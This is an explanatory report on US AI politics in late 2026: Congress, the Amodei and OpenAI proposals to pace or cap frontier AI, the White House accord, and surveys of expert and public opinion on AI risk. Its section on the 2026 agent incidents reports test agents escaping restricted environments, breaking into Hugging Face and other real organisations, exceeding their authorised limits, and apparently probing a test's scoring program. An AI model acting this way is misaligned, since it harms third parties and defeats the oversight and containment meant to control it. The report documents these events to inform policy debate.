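### Before the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to write bills.

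A Democratic majority makes a strict ceiling unlikely, but Democrats can't pass Trahan's floor alone. They would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Obernolte's support matters for this reason, but he agreed to a ceiling.

If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, and the New York and Illinois laws begin to apply on 1 January. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and may pass AI laws there. The administration can still sue states and withhold broadband money. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028.

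## The 2026 agent incidents and the calls to slow down

While Congress argued over which laws should apply to AI companies, AI agents were breaking into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running programs. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after these incidents, and by the end of November 2026 the heads of both companies were asking for limits on the whole industry.

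### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

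METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published outside reviews on 26 August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incidents support part of MIRI's argument, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them and worked around obstacles to reach it. But the incidents also weaken MIRI's claim that humanity gets no second attempt, since people could still stop the agents and study what had happened. MIRI could reply that developers will train away only the misbehaviour they can see.

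Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
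| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests, and its riskier training for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, after another agent escaped its restricted environment |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, until January at the earliest, and the general release of new frontier models |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

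### The employees' letter and a resignation

In July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for restraint, "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts the letter among the earlier calls behind OpenAI's November proposal. Amodei later gave his own plan the same title.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Signing a letter is weaker evidence of conviction, because an employee loses little if every company slows down together. The number of signatures still matters, because the signers work with models that the public has not seen.

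### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI development to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents at Hugging Face, which he described as a "fanatically devoted collective". He conceded that they hurt nobody and did little damage, but feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months.

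That forecast is specific enough to revisit in September 2027. But Amodei said only that agents could be capable of this by then, so he would not be proved wrong if no such incident happens.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit, he proposed using the time for better monitoring and containment, research on alignment, research on what happens inside models, and harder tests.

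His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which might require an antitrust exemption. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

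The evaluators matter because they could check whether companies keep their other promises. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much computing power its alignment team received in 2023, but an evaluator with an employee's access might have been able to. METR began this work at Anthropic in October. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says their access so far falls short of an employee's, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

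### The law Amodei proposes

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
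- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model to help build more capable ones.
- The government could stop a company from training or using a model if the model's abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

The new proposal goes much further than the state laws, which make companies disclose risks but let them release the model anyway. It also goes further than Amodei's own June proposal to test AI models like aircraft and block or reverse their release if they failed. Officials could now also act against a model that never left the company. This would close a gap in the European rules, which mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market.

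He wants the federal law to be mainly a floor, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just because they followed the rules. On both points he sides with the critics of the original FRONTIER Act. The hardest decision would be where to set the thresholds. With high thresholds, the last rule might never apply, while with low ones it could work much like a licensing system.

### Recursive self-improvement and what a wait would slow

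Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes the steps towards this. Engineers once wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

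Producing more code does not speed up progress by the same amount. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That is still a large effect, and it could grow if each model speeds up work on the next.

Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code to filter data, which draws little objection. At the other, models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. To separate the two, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones.

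Suppose each new model takes 180 days of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. Until then, researchers keep using the older models.

| Wait | Days until the fifth new model | Days spent building the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 11 |
| 14 days | 377 | 18 |
| 60 days | 450 | 30 |
| 90 days | 495 | 45 |

A 14-day wait delays the fifth model by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by three to five months. Progress still speeds up in every row. Even with a 90-day wait, the company builds the fifth model four times as fast as the first, because it can use slightly older models whose wait is over. Progress would probably accelerate less in reality, since a large training run takes weeks or months of computing however good the researchers' tools are.

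The wait would therefore give people time to examine a new model before it influenced the next one, but it would not keep progress at a steady speed. To do that, the agency would have to lengthen the wait as research got faster, or use its power to block training.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic's own rules are much weaker than the proposed law. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.

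Separately, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its security by January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow.

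| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days, and longer if an agency decides | 14 days, which Anthropic can change |
| Delay to training | Whenever abilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | At least six weeks, for one model |
| Who decides that a model is safe enough | The government, with licensed testers | Anthropic |
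| Which companies it binds | All frontier developers | Anthropic alone |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more skeptical, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October filing for the stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the claim easier to believe, because misleading investors has legal consequences.

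The exemption for safety research would be hard to police. Suppose a new model finds out why training sometimes teaches agents to cheat. The discovery makes future models safer, but it may also make them more capable, since agents that don't cheat finish more real work. Anthropic decides for itself whether this counts as safety research, unless METR's evaluators can see enough to object.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

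A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggest two principles for the industry. Companies should accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

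OpenAI's concern partly differs from Amodei's. Amodei wants time to align AI, whereas Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough, because people might get what they asked for from such a system without being able to judge its advice or refuse it.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

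perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a sentence has four pieces, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

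A company can use this number to track its own models, as long as it keeps the test the same. Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into pieces differently. If another company's model cuts the same sentence into eight pieces and also gives the whole sentence a probability of 1/256, its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so it looks twice as good although it predicted the sentence equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also need to agree on a secret test passage, since a model that has seen the passage in training will predict it too well.

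Perplexity has a deeper problem as a measure of danger. According to thezvi, the scores OpenAI published are for its base models, before the training that teaches them to act as agents. That training can make a model much better at hacking with little or no improvement in its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, who are worse than language models at predicting the next word but still do many things that models cannot. OpenAI recommends using other tests alongside perplexity, and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

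OpenAI's proposal doesn't put a number on the first limit. As Constantin points out, it also doesn't specify who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen if one didn't. It gives governments no specific role, although Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Both descriptions are fair. The principle would be a major concession from a company that once promised to build superintelligence, but its current wording is too vague for any company to violate.

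### The government's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI. According to InfoCom, he argues that China could catch up if the United States adopted strict rules.

On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". These promises are easier to check than many from 2023, because anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. It is much harder to find out whether the auditor has seen anything important or whether the company acted on the auditor's findings. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking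 its promises could endanger the public.

The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin regular talks, which the US calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's official statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In his September essay, Amodei imagined four levels of international agreement, which NDTV Profit lists as a ban on the most dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, then compulsory safety tests, then limits on self-improvement, then limits on the general pace of AI development. The incident channel doesn't commit either country to any of the four, though it could help them avoid mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack.

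Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic majorities to be more willing to regulate, though Trump could still veto their bills. In early December, the part of Amodei's programme closest to becoming law was a set of three export bills he supports, which would slow China instead of American companies. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that has to pass by the end of the year. One of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei argues that a bigger lead over China would give American companies more room to be careful.

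### What accelerationists see

Accelerationists can read the summer's events as a success for the existing system. No one was hurt, OpenAI found the cause, outsiders investigated, and companies fixed their tests without any new law. But this reading overstates OpenAI's control, since the company identified its own agents as the source only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

They mainly suspect that Anthropic wants a rule to protect its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules. A commentator on Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal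 ties to Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having an agency assign the auditors, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The waiting period is a poor way to protect the leading company. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, so it would restrict the leader most and let the others catch up. If Google were in the lead, though, the rule would help Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which led some critics to suspect that Anthropic wants to slow a race it might be losing.

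The argument about China is stronger. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the invented example, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the company's fifth model by three to five months, which could be most of a six-month lead. Chinese companies would gain that much only if they didn't depend on copying American models and had enough chips to use the time.

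### What transhumanists see

Amodei and Altman both justify restraint by pointing to what they hope AI will do for people. Amodei, who survived an early cancer, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 closely resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause near the end, when researchers have the most to study. Bostrom's reasoning also gives a rough test of the plan. In the earlier example, waiting a year was worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Amodei expects an extra year or two to lower the risk by far more than that, so a transhumanist who shares his estimate should support him. One who thinks the risk is already close to zero should see almost no benefit to weigh against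 the patients who would die during the delay.

OpenAI's limit fits transhumanism in another way, because it rises as human abilities do. Someone who expects people to merge with machines, as Kurzweil does, could accept the limit as temporary. Merging would still leave open who controls the connection, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* notes that Altman warned in September against power concentrating in a single person or company.

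### What advocates of regulation see

Many advocates of regulation liked the proposal but doubted that Anthropic meant it. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) was too sweeping when it said on 1 December that Amodei's ideas had met a "chilly reception" outside the company. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, called the essay very good. But he objected, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

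Lobbying is one of the better tests for regulatory capture, and on Bullock's evidence Anthropic did badly on it. He says some people at the company regard the October draft as a mistake, but he doesn't find that plausible. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggests that someone write them into a strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

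thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that lawmakers can stop a determined company from gaming them. He wants Amodei to explain what would give the tests and audits teeth. The power to block a model is part of the answer, but officials would still need a standard for using it.

### What doomers see

Doomers complain that pacing AI development does not stop it. In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of braking. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days delay the catastrophe by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it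 by 12 to 18 months, but Amodei would adopt those only if the law required them. Häggström assumes that research stops during each wait. If it continues with older models, as in the example above, the delay is about half as long.

Andrew Yoon, of the AI-safety group CivAI, similarly complained that the proposed rules would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to the tests, arguing that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a model will become dangerous, so companies could continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who sponsored the bill with Sanders, repeated their call for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

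The critics disagree about what a single company should do. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone and say publicly why. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this, and Häggström lists Vitalik Buterin, the founder of d/acc, among those who answered him. A company that stopped would lose its influence over the others, as Anthropic says, but its announcement might do more to persuade governments than repeated warnings from a company that carries on.

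Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his objections is that authoritarian states would get ahead, which a treaty like MIRI's might address. But he also says the benefits are great and AI can be built safely, so he might reject even a pause that China joined. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

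## What surveys show about who holds these views

Most of the people quoted so far argue about AI professionally. The three texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared each set out a whole worldview, but a voter or a researcher may accept one part and reject the rest. Surveys roughly show how many people accept each part. They provide the least information about transhumanist views, because pollsters seldom ask about ending aging or merging with machines.

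### Whether AI experts form camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He published the results in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

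Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found that certain answers tended to go together. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first view is close to Andreessen's and the second to MIRI's.

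However, beliefs can correlate without people dividing into two camps. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", and members of every profession disagreed with one another. Even among safety researchers, most chose "eventually, but not soon".

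Experts who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the technical name for MIRI's point that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to protect itself. Only 21% knew the term fairly well or better. The more familiar people were with it, the less they thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Answers differed more on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving system. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% said we can, compared with 41% of the others.

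Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who already worry may also be more likely to read about safety. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They were both well read and worried, which strengthens the correlation between the two. Field also had respondents read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology, and their views hardly changed. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per article, and they read for only a few minutes.

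### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appeared in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 10% responded. Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

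The median had doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but this probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

MIRI's treaty drafters claim that many experts put the risk at around 10%, and these results support them better than the older survey they cited. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Only 26% gave 25% or more, so MIRI's own estimate of over 90% is far from typical. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That conclusion is a little too strong, since most of the researchers thought the danger justified a lot of work on preventing it. But the answers are opinions about something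 that has never happened, so averaging them doesn't measure the risk.

Wording affects researchers' forecasts of dates much more than their estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so many researchers probably don't have a firm date in mind.

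The choice of respondents can matter even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question. The 90% of researchers who ignored AI Impacts' invitation may also differ from those who replied, though it isn't clear how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential, while Field warns that people interested in safety may be keener to answer. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew from.

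Researchers in the Nordic countries are also divided. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it, an answer that could not be recorded in a survey that accepts only numbers.

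### Forecasts and opinions from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public about the future of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that the institute launched on 20 April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face became public. In one question, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

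The panel forecasts progress and doesn't choose between policies, so its results can't show how many experts want a halt. Some of them are also easy to misread. According to a correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a rapid-progress scenario. The institute had first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it is a forecast of other people's opinions.

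In a small survey after the summer's incidents, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, possibly based on the same survey. Nobody asked these researchers the same question before the summer, so it is unclear whether the incidents changed their minds.

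In the Cybernews survey, nearly 64% of researchers found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good, so at least a tenth must have given both answers. Amodei's mix of hope and worry doesn't fit many classifications, but it doesn't seem unusual among researchers.

### What the American public fears

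Americans are more pessimistic than researchers about AI's effects. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares its results with those of a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center. In the newer study, 33% of people who work on AI and 10% of the public had a favourable view of its long-term impact, compared with 56% and 17% in Pew's. The gap between the two groups appears in both studies, but the studies used different samples, so the lower figures in the newer one aren't good evidence that opinion has become less favourable.

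In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public expected slower progress than either group of forecasters, so its pessimism doesn't seem to come from expecting very fast progress. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That doesn't mean a majority wanted it to slow down.

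In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the shares who saw a high risk of each:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
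| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% |

Most Americans therefore worry more about the dangers that Accountable Tech emphasises than about extinction. Still, a third is a large share for a view that critics describe as a cult. The question included no probability for "high risk", so one respondent may have meant 5% and another 60%.

Fear of losing control to AI also crosses party lines, though polls differ on how worried Republicans are. In a poll from 28 February to 2 March, reported in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) were more concerned than average. In the October poll, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Some of the difference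 may arise because a person can fear AI control without expecting extinction. Trump also called the danger a hoax between the two polls, and some Republicans may have adopted his view.

### How the wording changes the result

Two polls taken seven weeks apart asked which party would handle AI better. One was conducted for NBC News and is described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), and the other appears in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Each questioned about 1,000 registered voters and had a margin of error of about three percentage points.

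| Answer | NBC News, 27 February to 3 March | Fox News, 17 to 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 19% | 51% |
| Republicans | 20% | 46% |
| Neither is doing a good job | 33% | – |
| Both are about the same | 24% | – |

The balance between the parties was nearly the same in both polls. Of the NBC respondents who named a party, 49% chose the Democrats, compared with 53% in the Fox poll, a difference well within the margin of error. Overall support for the Democrats was more than twice as high in the Fox poll because nearly everyone in it picked a party, whereas 57% of NBC's respondents favoured neither. A Democratic campaign could quote the Fox poll to claim that most voters trust its party on AI, although most voters may have no preference.

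The same thing can happen with questions about slowing down. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. A month later, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, found that 69% of registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, "potentially threatening America's long-term global security". Advocates of a halt and accelerationists would therefore each have a poll to quote.

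If both results are roughly right, at least a third of Americans hold both views. The two are compatible, because a treaty that also bound China would satisfy both. But neither question made people choose between slowing AI at home and staying ahead of China. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a one-year pause at home if China could use it to catch up, and then whether they would accept a pause that China had agreed to. TechNet also found that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy. That is weak evidence of support for preemption, because the single policy could be much stricter than any state's law.

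### AI in the November exit polls

In NBC's exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) says NBC planned to interview people at more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races, and expected more than 75,000 people in its national sample, including some reached by phone or online. With so many respondents, the main risk of error is that people who agree to answer differ from those who don't.

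People who think AI is harmful don't necessarily vote on that basis. Lau and colleagues report a second result from the NBC exit poll, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. These voters may not overlap much with those who think AI is harmful. If two-thirds of voters thought AI harmful and half gave it a lot of weight when voting, the share who did both could be from a sixth to a half.

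The second question also let people name AI as one consideration among many. CNN's exit poll asked for a single top concern, and according to The Blaze the answers were the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so AI either wasn't on the list or had almost no support. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. So the exit polls do not show that AI caused the Democrats' victory.

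Polls are also a poor measure of how firmly people hold a view, because answering commits them to nothing. Votes on a single question are better evidence. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit, so many people cared enough about the local effects of AI to act. There was no comparable vote on superintelligence.

### Whether people who distrust companies trust the government

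Pew reported in 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. At least a fifth of adults therefore had little or no confidence in either. Among the experts Pew surveyed, the figures were 55% for companies and 53% for the government. Pew collected these answers in 2024, before Trump's second term, and opinions may have changed since.

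In the same survey, 58% of the public were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Accelerationists could take the 62% as support for leaving AI to the market, but many people seem to want officials to regulate AI even while doubting that they will do it well.

This combination may be less common elsewhere. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, a median of 55% said they did, compared with 44% in the United States. The European Union's power to withdraw a model may therefore be easier to defend in Europe than a similar power would be in America, although trust varied widely within Europe.

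Researchers worry about concentrated power too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts picked the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power second, with 23.5%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. They disagreed about which rules would help, and some thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

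Someone who distrusts both companies and officials has reason to prefer rules that leave little to either's judgment, such as requirements to publish test results, flat bans and the right to sue, over a licensing agency. Pollsters could test whether voters agree by asking them to choose between specific rules instead of asking whether they want more regulation.
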